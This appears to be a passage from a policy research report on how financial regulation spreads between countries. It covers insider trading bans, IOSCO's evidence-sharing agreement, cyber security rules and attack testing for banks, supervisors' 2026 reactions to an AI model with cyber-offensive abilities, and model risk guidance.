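Among the 35 listed countries that had prosecuted someone for insider trading, the first case came a median of five years after the law. This understates the delay because it leaves out the 18 countries that had a law but no case. Mexico had gone 23 years without a case, and Nigeria 19.

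To measure the effect of insider trading laws, Bhattacharya and Daouk removed the part of each country's stock returns that risk explains and looked for changes in the rest. The cost of equity did not change measurably when a country introduced a law, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution. A first prosecution may coincide with other improvements, such as a better-run regulator, so the fall probably reflects more than the prosecution itself.

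### Whether an unenforced ban does harm

The 2009 paper goes further and argues that an unenforced ban can be worse than no ban, because only scrupulous people obey it, which leaves insider trading to everyone else. This can happen because insiders who trade get some protection from other insiders' trading. Polluting doesn't protect anyone from other polluters, so a law against pollution could not backfire in this way.

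The model has γ insiders for every ordinary trader. Each insider has a tip that is right with probability $q$, and a share turns out to be worth 1 more or 1 less than expected. Without a law, all insiders trade on their rough tips, and the discount that companies have to accept when they sell shares is

$$D_{\text{no law}} = (2q-1)\,\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

Under an unenforced ban only a fraction $f$ of the insiders still trade, but these pay to make their information perfect. The discount becomes

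$$D_{\text{unenforced}} = \frac{f\gamma}{1+f\gamma}$$

Suppose there is one insider for every two ordinary traders, tips are right 60% of the time, and half the insiders ignore the law. An unenforced ban then roughly triples the discount, from about 0.07 with no law to 0.20.

The weak point in the model is the step where lawbreakers buy better information. Bhattacharya and Daouk attribute this to the lack of competition, but in their equations perfect information is worth $2(1-q)$ more per share than a rough tip, however many rivals an insider has. Insiders buy perfect information only under the ban because they can trade two shares there, compared with one where there is no law. If they could trade the same number in both cases, an unenforced ban would never be worse than no ban. Larger trades may be realistic when there are fewer insiders, but the model assumes them.

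Bhattacharya and Daouk used monthly stock returns from the 55 countries, up to 1998. They estimated the cost of equity, the law and its enforcement jointly, since a high cost of equity might prompt a government to pass a law. After a ban that nobody enforced, the cost of equity rose in emerging markets but did not change significantly in developed ones. Unenforced bans also seemed to make shares harder to trade in both groups.

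The cost of equity result held when the researchers replaced the label "emerging market" with a corruption index or a measure of capital controls. It did not hold with the share of foreign investors, the legal protection of small shareholders or a survey measure of trust, although two of these were weak tests because they had only one value per country.

The main estimate for emerging markets is 2.7 percentage points a month, or more than 30 points a year, which is so large that it is hard to believe as an increase in the return shareholders require. A simpler regression gives about 1 point a month.

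The timing of the first prosecutions is another problem, because the study infers required returns from actual returns, which also depend on luck. Of the 17 emerging markets on the list that had prosecuted someone, 13 did so for the first time in 1993 or later, including six in 1996. Much of the evidence on enforced bans in emerging markets therefore comes from the financial crises of 1997 and 1998, when share prices fell sharply. Low returns in those years would look like a low cost of equity. Bhattacharya and Daouk's results hold when they add a separate term for each year, but those terms would not fully remove the effect of a crisis that hit emerging markets hardest.

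There is stronger evidence that a ban without prosecutions does no measurable good than that it does harm. Prosecutions have mixed results too. *Insider trading laws and stock price informativeness*, which uses data from 48 countries between 1980 and 2003, found that share prices reflected more information about individual companies after the first enforcement, but mainly in developed markets. In emerging markets the amount of information in prices hardly changed, apparently because insiders' trades had been adding information and now largely stopped. Bhattacharya and Daouk cite a study by Arturo Bris which found that enforcement made insider trading more common and more profitable, perhaps because the few insiders who remained faced less competition.

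### Who adopts and who enforces

Adoption and enforcement also seem to depend on different connections. In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman (2010) studied insider trading rules in 116 countries from 1977 to 2006. Countries whose regulators had direct ties to powerful foreign regulators were more likely to adopt the rules. IOSCO members were more likely to enforce the rules after adopting them.

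One possible explanation is that a powerful regulator mainly wants to see a law passed, while regular meetings with colleagues teach a young agency how to bring a case. Selection could also produce this pattern, because a government that pays for a capable regulator is likely both to send it to IOSCO's meetings and to let it prosecute people. The study does show that adopting a rule and enforcing it are associated with different ties, a difference that a single measure of "being in the network" would miss.

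### An agreement to collect evidence

An insider trader can use a broker in one country and a shell company in another, and the regulator investigating the case has no legal power to demand records in either. Regulators used to depend on slow requests through courts and governments, or on memoranda of understanding signed with one foreign regulator at a time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, heads of state wanted better ways to find terrorist money in financial markets, and in 2002 IOSCO's members began to sign a Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding (MMoU) that covers them all.

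IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a signatory needs the legal power to gather information relevant to enforcement cases, share it with foreign regulators for the uses the MMoU allows, and keep it confidential. This information includes bank and brokerage records, transaction records and the identity of an account's real owner, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross-border market misconduct*. Domestic bank secrecy must not prevent this sharing. The MMoU is not legally binding and does not override domestic law, so a country whose laws forbid such sharing has to change them before it can sign.

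IOSCO checks this before it admits anybody. An applicant answers nine questions and attaches the laws that support each answer. One of seven verification teams, made up of specialists in enforcement and cross-border information sharing, compares the answers with the laws and writes a report, which the applicant can comment on in draft. A screening group then makes a recommendation, and three committee chairs decide. The whole process took 14 months on average, as Silvers (2021) notes in *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*

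Applicants that lack a necessary power can go on a public list, in Appendix B, of members committed to seeking it. By then they have learned from the application exactly which laws are in the way, and they can take those findings to their legislatures. An undated copy of the list from the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, includes Russia, Peru, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates.

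### How IOSCO pressed the rest

Signing the agreement was voluntary at first, but IOSCO later told all its members to sign by 2010 and threatened to make membership depend on it. Investment Executive reported that by June of that year, 67 jurisdictions had qualified and another 43 had completed the verification but still had obstacles to remove.

In September 2013, when 97 of 125 eligible members had signed the agreement to share evidence, according to Global Custodian, IOSCO decided to restrict the influence of the others. It argued that they offered "potential safe havens" for wrongdoers (quoted from a summary by the law firm CMS, *IOSCO*, 2013). IOSCO kept a watch-list of non-signatories, and during 2014 they gradually lost leadership positions, committee seats and voting rights. Non-signatories also use a form to state when they will finish each step towards an application and whether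 they need help amending their legislation, so IOSCO offered assistance as well as penalties.

Some national regulators also applied pressure. Hong Kong expects foreign companies that want to list there to come from a jurisdiction whose regulator can cooperate. India required foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to live in a country that had signed the MMoU or an agreement with the Indian regulator, according to Markets Media's *Iosco Tightens Cross-Border Cooperation*. A government that did not care about IOSCO committee seats might still want its companies and investors to have access to these markets. The MMoU now has 131 signatories, by IOSCO's count.

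### Whether regulators followed their partners

Van der Heijden and Schalk (2020), in *Network relationships and standard adoption*, recorded when 104 agencies signed:

| Year | 2002 | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies that had signed | 7 | 23 | 28 | 43 | 48 | 62 | 76 | 91 | 101 |

On these figures, the MMoU passed the halfway mark in 2009, seven years after it opened. This slightly overstates its speed, because the sample of 104 agencies includes only those that had signed by 2016. Measured against the 125 members eligible in 2013, it reached the halfway mark in 2010. Either way, it spread faster than Basel II and far faster than insider trading bans.

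To see whether agencies influenced one another, Van der Heijden and Schalk treated two agencies as partners if they had already signed a bilateral memorandum of understanding. They then used a stochastic actor-oriented model, which jointly estimates how a network grows and how its members behave, because similar agencies may become partners and sign the evidence-sharing agreement at similar times without influencing each other.

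The outcome is the hazard of signing, roughly the chance that an agency which has not yet signed will do so in the next short period. If a share $s$ of an agency's partners have signed, the hazard is multiplied by

$$e^{\,b \times s}$$

compared with an agency none of whose partners have signed. The estimate of the exposure coefficient $b$ was 2.117 for 2002 to 2007. With half of its partners signed up, an agency's hazard was therefore $e^{1.06}$, or about 2.9, times as high. For 2007 to 2011 the coefficient was 3.328, which makes the multiplier about 5.3.

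Both effects are statistically significant but imprecisely estimated. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 1.1 to 7.3 for the first multiplier and from 1.5 to 19 for the second. Van der Heijden and Schalk suggest that the financial crisis made regulators pay more attention to their partners, but the intervals are so wide that partners' influence may not have grown at all.

They also tested whether an agency was more likely to sign if its partners were well connected. If powerful agencies were pushing others to sign, a partner at the centre of the network should have had more influence than one at the edge. They found no such effect and concluded that learning and emulation explain the spread better than coercion does.

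That conclusion seems too strong. The result does not really contradict Bach and Newman, because the number of agreements an agency has signed is a poor measure of its power. The SEC's influence, for example, comes largely from the size of American markets. An agency could also follow its partners without learning from them or imitating them, simply because the MMoU becomes more useful as more of the regulators it deals with join.

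After 2011 the effect is no longer statistically significant (the coefficient is −1.402). Van der Heijden and Schalk think IOSCO's penalties had replaced the influence of partners, and the dates fit. But almost three quarters of the sample had signed by 2011, so most of the remaining agencies probably had many partners that had already signed, which leaves little variation for estimating the effect. Only 25 agencies signed in this last period. The data cannot show how many would have signed without the threats, but 15 signed in 2012 alone, which suggests that IOSCO's pressure had some effect.

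### What the agreement changed

Regulators made 3,330 requests for assistance under the MMoU in 2016 and 4,803 in 2017, of which the United States made only about an eighth. Silvers summarises an earlier study that found cross-border enforcement was about three times as likely once the MMoU linked two regulators, after controlling for other factors. Another study found that the financial reports of foreign companies listed in the United States became less opaque. That would put the MMoU on the third step of the ladder, where firms change their behaviour.

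Most of the other research is about investors, who should be more willing to buy foreign shares if someone can police the companies that issue them. *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020) studied companies listed both at home and in the United States. The SEC is supposed to oversee these companies, but most of the evidence it needs is abroad. After the home regulator signed the agreement, foreign investment in these companies increased by $110 billion relative to companies from the same countries without an American listing.

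An earlier version of the study, described in Chicago Booth Review's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit* (2018), covered 1,232 mutual funds from 65 countries. American funds put 2% more into the companies with American listings, while funds from elsewhere put in 7% more. Investors from third countries apparently benefited from the SEC's work without paying for it.

Some foreign shares trade in the United States as depositary receipts, certificates that stand for the shares. Ownership by non-American investors rose for receipts registered with the SEC but not for unregistered ones, which the SEC does not oversee in the same way. General enthusiasm for a country's large companies should have raised ownership of both, so the difference strengthens the case that the SEC played a role.

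The $110 billion is a difference between two groups of companies, and some or all of it may have moved from one group to the other. According to Silvers, who worked on both studies, Lang and colleagues found no net change in investment between countries.

Silvers's own study looks for such a change, using an IMF survey of cross-border shareholdings from 2001 to 2017. It takes advantage of the fact that the MMoU links two countries only when both have signed. Singapore signed in 2005 and was immediately linked to Germany, but its link to Denmark dates from 2006 and its link to Switzerland from 2010. If the MMoU matters, Singapore's investment in Denmark should rise in 2006 relative to its investment in Switzerland. In simplified form, the model is

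$$E[I_{ijt}] = \exp(\lambda M_{ijt} + a_{it} + b_{jt} + c_{ij} + d_{ij}t)$$

where $I_{ijt}$ is what investors in country $i$ hold in country $j$ at the end of year $t$, and $M_{ijt}$ is 1 if the MMoU links the two countries and 0 if it doesn't. The term $a_{it}$ absorbs anything that changes country $i$'s foreign investment generally in that year, and $b_{jt}$ does the same for the attractiveness of country $j$. The last two terms allow each pair of countries its own level and its own steady trend. The full model also controls for bilateral memoranda and for trade, tax and investment treaties.

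Silvers estimates $\lambda$ at 0.105, so a link is associated with 11% more investment. When he shuffled the signing years among the countries 1,000 times, only 32 shuffles produced a larger effect than the real years did. The MMoU also made no difference where the receiving country had capital controls. This supports the estimate, because an agreement between regulators cannot help investors who are not allowed to buy.

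The design is careful, but the headline numbers warrant some caution. Silvers converts the 11% into about $1.8 trillion by applying it to all cross-border shareholdings in the survey, including those between countries with no link. The model compares linked pairs with other pairs, so its estimate does not separate new investment from money that investors moved out of countries without a link. A more traditional estimation method gives 20% instead of 11%.

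Some of the breakdowns are also odd. Investors from countries with a strong rule of law put 32% more into countries where it is weak and 10% more into countries where it is strong, but nothing extra into those in between. Silvers suggests that countries with a weak rule of law have the most to gain and those with a strong one make the best partners. That is possible, but such a flexible explanation would fit many patterns. There is good evidence that investors noticed the MMoU and moved money in response, but the total they added is much less certain.

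### Why a signature was worth more than a statute

Investors reacted quickly to the MMoU. 78% of the effect Silvers measured appeared in the year that two countries were linked, when few investigations could have finished. With insider trading bans, the cost of equity changed only after a prosecution. The difference is probably because regulators were screened before they could sign the MMoU. A parliament can pass a ban without giving anyone the powers or the budget to enforce it, but a regulator could not sign until other regulators had read its laws and found the powers there. A signature was therefore evidence that the regulator had those powers. Most soft law, including IOSCO's public report on AI, has no such admission test.

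The other difference is that another regulator notices when a signatory does nothing. Victims of insider trading rarely know who harmed them, or that anyone did, so a regulator that never looks for insiders gets few complaints. But a regulator that ignores a request under the MMoU is ignoring a foreign regulator whose help it may soon need. Reported cases of non-compliance were relatively rare, though this comes from a 2007 report by IOSCO itself. Screening applicants might not have been enough on its own, since outside assessors' grades on the Basel Core Principles are a poor guide to how sound banks are.

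But the MMoU was also easier to keep. Prosecuting insiders means taking on well-connected people at home, while answering a foreign request mostly takes staff time once the law permits it. Van der Heijden and Schalk note that the MMoU probably requires less adjustment than capital rules do, and they chose to study it partly because networks were likely to matter. Screening and foreign requests may not work as well for a rule that powerful domestic firms want to avoid.

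In March 2017 IOSCO introduced a more demanding version, the Enhanced MMoU. It adds powers to obtain audit papers and telephone and internet records, to compel people to attend interviews and to advise on freezing assets, according to SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from the Hong Kong regulator. Eight years later it had 30 signatories, including three that joined in May 2025, Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025) reports. The original had more than twice as many after eight years. The extra powers are harder to get through a legislature, and regulators that can already exchange bank records have less to gain from them. IOSCO is also only encouraging members to upgrade, whereas by the same stage it had backed the original with a deadline and a threat.

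## Cyber security guidance for financial firms

Cyber security rules are the closest precedent for AI rules. In both areas, the risk is technical and changes quickly, much of it comes from outside suppliers, and supervisors have few specialists. Banks have less reason to resist cyber security rules than capital requirements, since hackers steal from banks too. But when an attack stops payments or exposes customers' data, other people bear part of the harm, so without rules a bank may spend too little on prevention.

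### New York's rule and its copies

The New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervises insurers, state-chartered banks and other financial firms. Its cyber security rule, which took effect on 1 March 2017, requires each firm to assess its risks, put someone in charge of security, test its defences, control access to its data, check its suppliers and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Each firm also has to certify to NYDFS every year that it complies.

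The state insurance commissioners had started work on cyber security earlier. Their association, the NAIC, set up a cyber security group in 2014 and adopted two general documents in 2015, according to NAIC's *Project History* (2017). It began drafting a model law in March 2016. The early drafts differed considerably from New York's rule, but the last two borrowed much of its terminology, structure and concepts, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Insurance Data Security Model Law*. The NAIC adopted the model law in October 2017, seven months after New York's rule took effect (National Law Review, *NAIC Adopts Insurance Data Security Model Law*, 2017).

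This copying is unusually well documented. New York's superintendent, Maria Vullo, confirmed that she and her staff had worked closely with the drafters of the model law, Mondaq (2017) reports. The drafters wrote that a firm complying with New York's rule also complies with the model law, in a note shown in a marked-up copy from TALHI (2018), a Texas insurers' association. They made a similar allowance for insurers that already follow the federal health privacy law, according to a comparison by CIAB (2017), an association of insurance brokers. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission named New York's rule and the model law as the main sources for its proposal on data security at lenders and other financial firms that are not banks.

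The states then had to pass the model law one by one. South Carolina was first, in 2018, according to Continuum GRC's *Growing Number of States Passing Insurance Data Security Laws* (2019). CIAB (2020) counted eleven states with laws in line with it by October 2020. Maine and North Dakota followed in early 2021, when seven more states had bills pending (Dissent, *Maine and North Dakota Are Latest States*, 2021). RadarFirst's *A Comprehensive Guide to the NAIC Model Law* counts 21 states by the end of May 2022, and CompassMSP counts at least 28 jurisdictions by early 2026.

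Those last two companies sell compliance services, and RadarFirst wrongly believes that Congress passed the model law, so the counts need some caution. The NAIC has 56 members, including the District of Columbia and five territories, which makes 28 exactly half. The model law therefore took about eight years to reach the halfway mark, roughly as long as IOSCO's evidence-sharing agreement took among more than 100 countries. Legislatures are the likely reason, since each of them has to vote on the model law. (For AI the commissioners later chose a bulletin, which needs no vote.)

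The threat of federal legislation may have sped up state adoption for a while. In October 2017 the US Treasury urged the states to adopt the model law quickly and recommended that Congress step in if they had not produced uniform rules within five years. At least 21 states adopted the law before that deadline, and only about seven more did so in the three and a half years after May 2022. Adoption often slows over time anyway, so this is weak evidence at best that the threat had an effect.

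States also changed the model law when they copied it. Michigan gives insurers ten business days to report an incident, while Ohio gives them three. CIAB (2020) found that most states had kept the general framework but varied the details. NAIC's *Implementation of Model Act #668* (2026) warns that its official map does not show whether a state's law contains every element of the model.

### London's attack tests and their copies

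A New York firm mostly reports on its own defences, whereas CBEST, a scheme the Bank of England launched in 2014, tests a bank's defences with a simulated attack. A specialist company first studies who might want to attack the bank and what they would be after. A second team then imitates such an attacker against the bank's live systems, with only a handful of the bank's staff aware of the test. Afterwards the testers and the bank review what happened, and the bank agrees a plan with its supervisor to fix the weaknesses.

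The Dutch central bank started a similar scheme, TIBER-NL, in 2016. In May 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a common framework that drew on both. Belgium and Denmark had national versions by the end of that year, and Germany, Ireland and Sweden joined in 2019. Outside the EU, Hong Kong announced attack simulations for banks in 2016, and Singapore's banking association published guidelines in 2018. Saudi Arabia had a scheme by 2019, Australia by 2020 and Canada by 2023.

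Within Europe, supervisors openly copied each other's testing schemes, including the name. The evidence of copying outside Europe is weaker. The schemes share a distinctive sequence, with research on likely attackers before the test attack, and the G7 countries endorsed that sequence in a short text in October 2018. But security companies were selling such tests before any supervisor asked for them, so some supervisors may have copied the industry rather than each other.

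European authorities had a practical reason to copy the design exactly. A bank with branches in six countries doesn't want six teams running test attacks on its live systems in the same year. If all six supervisors use the same kind of test, they can all accept the result of one test. Like the IOSCO agreement, the framework becomes more useful as more countries use it.

### Principles that everyone shares

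The third line of copying begins with two international texts from 2016. In June, IOSCO and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a committee of central banks, issued guidance on cyber resilience for the clearing houses, payment systems and other market infrastructures that connect banks. In October, the G7 published eight "fundamental elements" of cyber security for the financial sector, including governance, monitoring, response and recovery.

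The CPMI-IOSCO guidance clearly influenced other supervisors. The ECB turned it into detailed expectations for payment systems and other infrastructures in December 2018, and the Bank of Canada did something similar in 2021. The influence of the G7 elements is harder to trace because they are so general that a supervisor could satisfy all eight without changing its existing rules.

When the FSB surveyed its 25 member jurisdictions in 2017, all of them had published rules or guidance on cyber security for at least part of the financial sector. There were 56 schemes in total, and 18 jurisdictions planned to issue more. All 25 reported drawing on existing national or international standards. The Basel Committee's 2018 survey of practices found that most supervisors relied on the same few sources, mainly the CPMI-IOSCO guidance and general standards from the American standards agency NIST and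 the International Organization for Standardization.

The same two surveys show that this agreement settled little. There were 56 schemes in 25 jurisdictions, so an international bank had to answer similar questions in many different forms. The Basel Committee found no standard set of metrics for cyber resilience, so supervisors could not easily compare banks. It also found that skilled staff were scarce.

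In a 2023 paper on a "second generation" of cyber rules, the Financial Stability Institute said the first generation had mostly told banks to set up a security programme. Under the newer rules, supervisors assume that some attacks will succeed, and ask how quickly a bank can recover, what happens if a supplier fails and how the bank has tested for both. Authorities in poorer countries tended to write more prescriptive rules, perhaps because their banks and inspectors had less experience.

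The Basel Committee (2026) published another survey of practices in June, covering only unintentional technology failures. Every jurisdiction surveyed had rules or guidance on technology risk, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. Banks still had trouble working out how their systems depended on one another and finding people who could do that work.

### A checklist and a live attack

Supervisors use a governance checklist to check whether a bank has the right arrangements, such as a security chief, a supplier policy, an incident plan and a board that discusses them. The evidence is documents and signatures, which are easy enough to collect from thousands of firms and show which ones have done nothing. They can't show whether the arrangements work, because a bank may have an excellent policy on updating software but still have 4,000 computers that nobody has updated.

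A live attack test checks whether a capable intruder could reach a firm's critical systems and whether anyone would notice. It produces a record of what happened, so a bank whose monitoring team missed the intruders for several weeks cannot argue that its monitoring is adequate. But each test covers only the routes that one team tried, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. The tests also take months, and their cost limits them to large or important firms.

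The supervisor can fine a firm for missing an item on the checklist or for filing a false certificate, because both breach the rule. A bad attack test usually leads to a list of repairs with dates instead, and TIBER-EU has no pass mark. This leniency is sensible because the bank helps to choose what the testers attack. If a bad result led to a fine, the bank would steer them towards its strongest systems, much as German banks reported lower risks once their estimates counted towards capital.

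Attack tests also produce documents that would be dangerous if leaked. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC agreed that US banks could identify "highly sensitive" examination material, such as detailed penetration test results, for extra protection (Orrick, *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials*, 2026). The agencies also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if a material breach exposes confidential supervisory information (Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, 2026). In 2025 the OCC had discovered that intruders had been reading its email.

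The attack test is clearly a stronger safety measure than the checklist, because it makes the firm test its defences and gives the supervisor a result to act on. Yet the checklist spread much further. Almost any supervisor can send out a questionnaire, but an attack test needs specialist companies, a few supervisors who understand the results and banks that can withstand the test.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

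The European Union made both instruments binding. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which became law in December 2022 and has applied since 17 January 2025, covers about twenty types of financial firm. All of them must have a framework for managing technology risk, though the smallest have lighter duties. Firms that their supervisors select must also undergo a live attack test, normally at least every three years. This testing began as a voluntary scheme in London and became a legal duty in the EU after the United Kingdom had left. The ECB revised TIBER-EU in 2025 to match DORA.

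DORA also applies to some technology suppliers. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate national supervisors of banks, insurers and securities markets, can designate a technology company as critical, inspect it and issue recommendations. A company that obstructs them faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the large cloud providers but no specialist AI developer. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can as a last resort make banks stop using that supplier, though this is hard to imagine for a large cloud provider.

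Incident reporting was the most obvious case of fragmentation. A bank active on both sides of the Atlantic may have to tell its American federal supervisor within 36 hours of finding a serious incident, and New York's regulator within 72 hours. Under DORA it must report within four hours of classing an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it. Fuller reports are due within 72 hours and within a month. The FSB worked on this for several years and in April 2025 published FIRE, a common format for incident reports. FIRE standardises what a report contains but leaves each authority to set its own deadlines and triggers. Adoption is voluntary, and there is no published count of the authorities that use it.

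### Whether firms became safer

NYDFS brought its first charges under the cyber rule in July 2020, against the insurer First American Title. That was more than three years after the rule took effect, while the median delay for insider trading bans was five years. The case ended in 2023 with a $1 million penalty. In 2021 a mortgage lender paid $1.5 million after examiners found a breach it had not reported. The vision insurer EyeMed paid $4.5 million in 2022, and PayPal paid $2 million in 2025. In several cases NYDFS also objected that the firm had certified its compliance, so the yearly certificate is useful in enforcement, though mostly after something has gone wrong.

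New York's rule has therefore reached the second step of the ladder, enforcement, and probably the third, since firms required to install extra login checks did so. The states that adopted the model law have no comparable public record of enforcement.

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares breaches at firms under New York's rule with breaches at similar firms elsewhere. Such a study would be difficult because a reporting rule changes how many breaches become known. If firms suffer 100 breaches a year and report 40, a new rule that prevents 20 breaches and gets firms to report 90% of the rest would raise the official number from 40 to 72, even though actual breaches fell from 100 to 80. The nearest evidence concerns a simpler measure, state laws requiring companies to tell customers about breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang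 and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%.

Test findings are more plentiful and not very reassuring. The Bank of England's summaries of CBEST results repeatedly report weaknesses in the same basic areas, such as access rights, system configuration and monitoring. In 2022 CPMI and IOSCO looked at 37 market infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions and found that a few still had inadequate plans for resuming operations within two hours of an attack, six years after the guidance that set this target. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover if an attack corrupted their main databases, and had 28 of them carry out a recovery test. It concluded that the banks had recovery plans but needed to improve them.

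The ECB's latest yearly review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three quarters poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). These results are poor given that DORA began to apply almost two years earlier. They show that formal adoption, which was complete on the first day, is a poor guide to the state of the banks. They don't show that DORA failed, because a deficiency can be minor and supervisors with a more detailed rulebook find more of them.

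### Supervisors and frontier models in 2026

The arrival of AI models that can find and exploit software weaknesses provided a fresh test of how fast supervisors move. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of such abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no model had done in its tests before, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review*. Defenders can use these models too, but *A Mythos moment?*, a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that the costs may favour attackers. Financial authorities responded in this order:

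- **7 April:** On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports. A White House adviser later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).
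- **By 20 April:** South Korean supervisors had met financial firms' security officers, Singapore had told firms to "redouble efforts", two Australian regulators were monitoring the risk, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) had promised a testing framework and a task force (Murdoch and Ngui (2026), in *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks*, collected these reactions).
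- **Early May:** Australia's bank supervisor called for a step change in how firms manage AI risk. The securities regulator followed with a letter telling boards to rely on evidence such as test results and independent validation, as Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) reports.
- **May:** The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement in the United Kingdom on governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection and recovery.
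- **21 May:** NYDFS sent out two letters, neither of which imposes new legal requirements, according to Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026).
- **Around 1 June:** Hong Kong's bank supervisor told banks to stay vigilant in HKMA's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026). The city's securities regulator sent a similar circular, and Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* compares the two.
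- **7 July:** The ECB's top bank supervisor wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's significant banks: Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, asked each of them for an action plan by 31 October. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the whole financial system, published a warning the same day.
- **31 July:** The three ESAs issued a joint statement, the European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), with an annex of suggested measures.
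- **28 August:** The chair of the FSB warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI and cyber risk, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports.

The timing suggests a common shock. Authorities in the United States, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Hong Kong all reacted within two weeks of the same announcement, before there was any text to copy. The later texts also agree on much, including faster software updates, closer checks on suppliers and more attention from boards. But supervisors had been asking for most of this for years. The British authorities wrote that they were bringing together existing messages and did not intend to introduce new expectations. Supervisors had copied one another's checklists over the previous decade, which is partly why they could agree within weeks.

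Supervisors copied some wording, most clearly within the EU. Buch told banks to review their risk limits and add "metrics, tolerance thresholds and control measures" that cover their own use of AI models and any indirect exposure. Published 24 days later, the European Supervisory Authorities' *EBA, EIOPA and ESMA call for enhanced governance and consistent supervision* (2026) repeats Buch's sentence almost word for word without attributing it, though it acknowledges in general terms that the ESAs took the ECB's work into account.

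Other similarities in Europe came from coordination. In its warning, the ESRB welcomes the ECB letter published the same day, so the two bodies must have known each other's plans. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) also issued a supporting press release that day, *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026). Some national authorities passed the texts on, as Austria's FMA did in *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* and Malta's MFSA did in *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*. Counting these notices as separate adoptions would overestimate how far the guidance spread.

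Evidence of copying between continents is weaker. The British statement and the Hong Kong circular both describe a "step change", but that phrase is common in writing about AI. Of the 13 references listed at the end of Buch's letter, only the British joint statement comes from another country's financial authorities. Most of the others come from cyber security agencies, including those of Singapore, Canada and Australia. Financial supervisors may therefore be learning less from one another than from the same cyber security agencies.

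The FSB's 25 jurisdictions are a convenient sample for measuring speed. At least ten of them had a written text from a financial supervisor within three months of the announcement, if New York counts for the United States. Six of the ten are the EU and five of its members, which are covered by the same ECB letter. South Korea and Singapore had also reacted publicly, which brings the total to twelve, just under half. No case from earlier decades was nearly as fast.

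Most of these texts contain few requests that a supervisor could check. The ESAs' annex states that it adds no requirements. The main exception is the ECB letter, which set a deadline, invoked DORA and made the inspectors assigned to each bank responsible for following up. Buch also told banks to deal "without delay" with open findings from earlier inspections and from the 2024 stress test, so some banks had evidently left known weaknesses unfixed. To free up staff for this work, the ECB postponed its yearly technology questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027.

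Suppliers remain the harder problem, because a bank can't update software until the company that makes it has fixed the flaw. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for European authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The ESAs have questioned the critical suppliers they oversee under DORA and plan to cover AI threats in their 2027 examinations. New York has gone further in law. *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes amendments to a state AI law under which the state's financial supervisor is gaining authority over the risk programmes of large frontier AI developers.

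## Guidance on model risk, from the United States outward

Besides calculating capital requirements, banks use models to decide who gets a credit card, value bonds and flag payments that look like money laundering. Model risk management is a bank's procedures for checking that its models are sound and that staff use them properly. American supervisors issued broad guidance on it in April 2011, and supervisors in Britain, Canada and India later borrowed from that text. In April 2026 the Americans replaced the text with much looser guidance.

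### What the 2011 guidance asked banks to do

Before the 2008 crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how likely losses were to occur together, and too few people challenged the results, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article. An OCC text from 2000 dealt mainly with validation, the checking of a model by someone other than its builder. Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) widened the scope to everything a bank does with a model. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its number in the Federal Reserve's series of supervision and regulation letters. The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

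Under SR 11-7, a model is a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be expert opinions, as long as the output is a number. The definition can therefore cover a spreadsheet that values bonds, but not a lawyer's written opinion on a contract.

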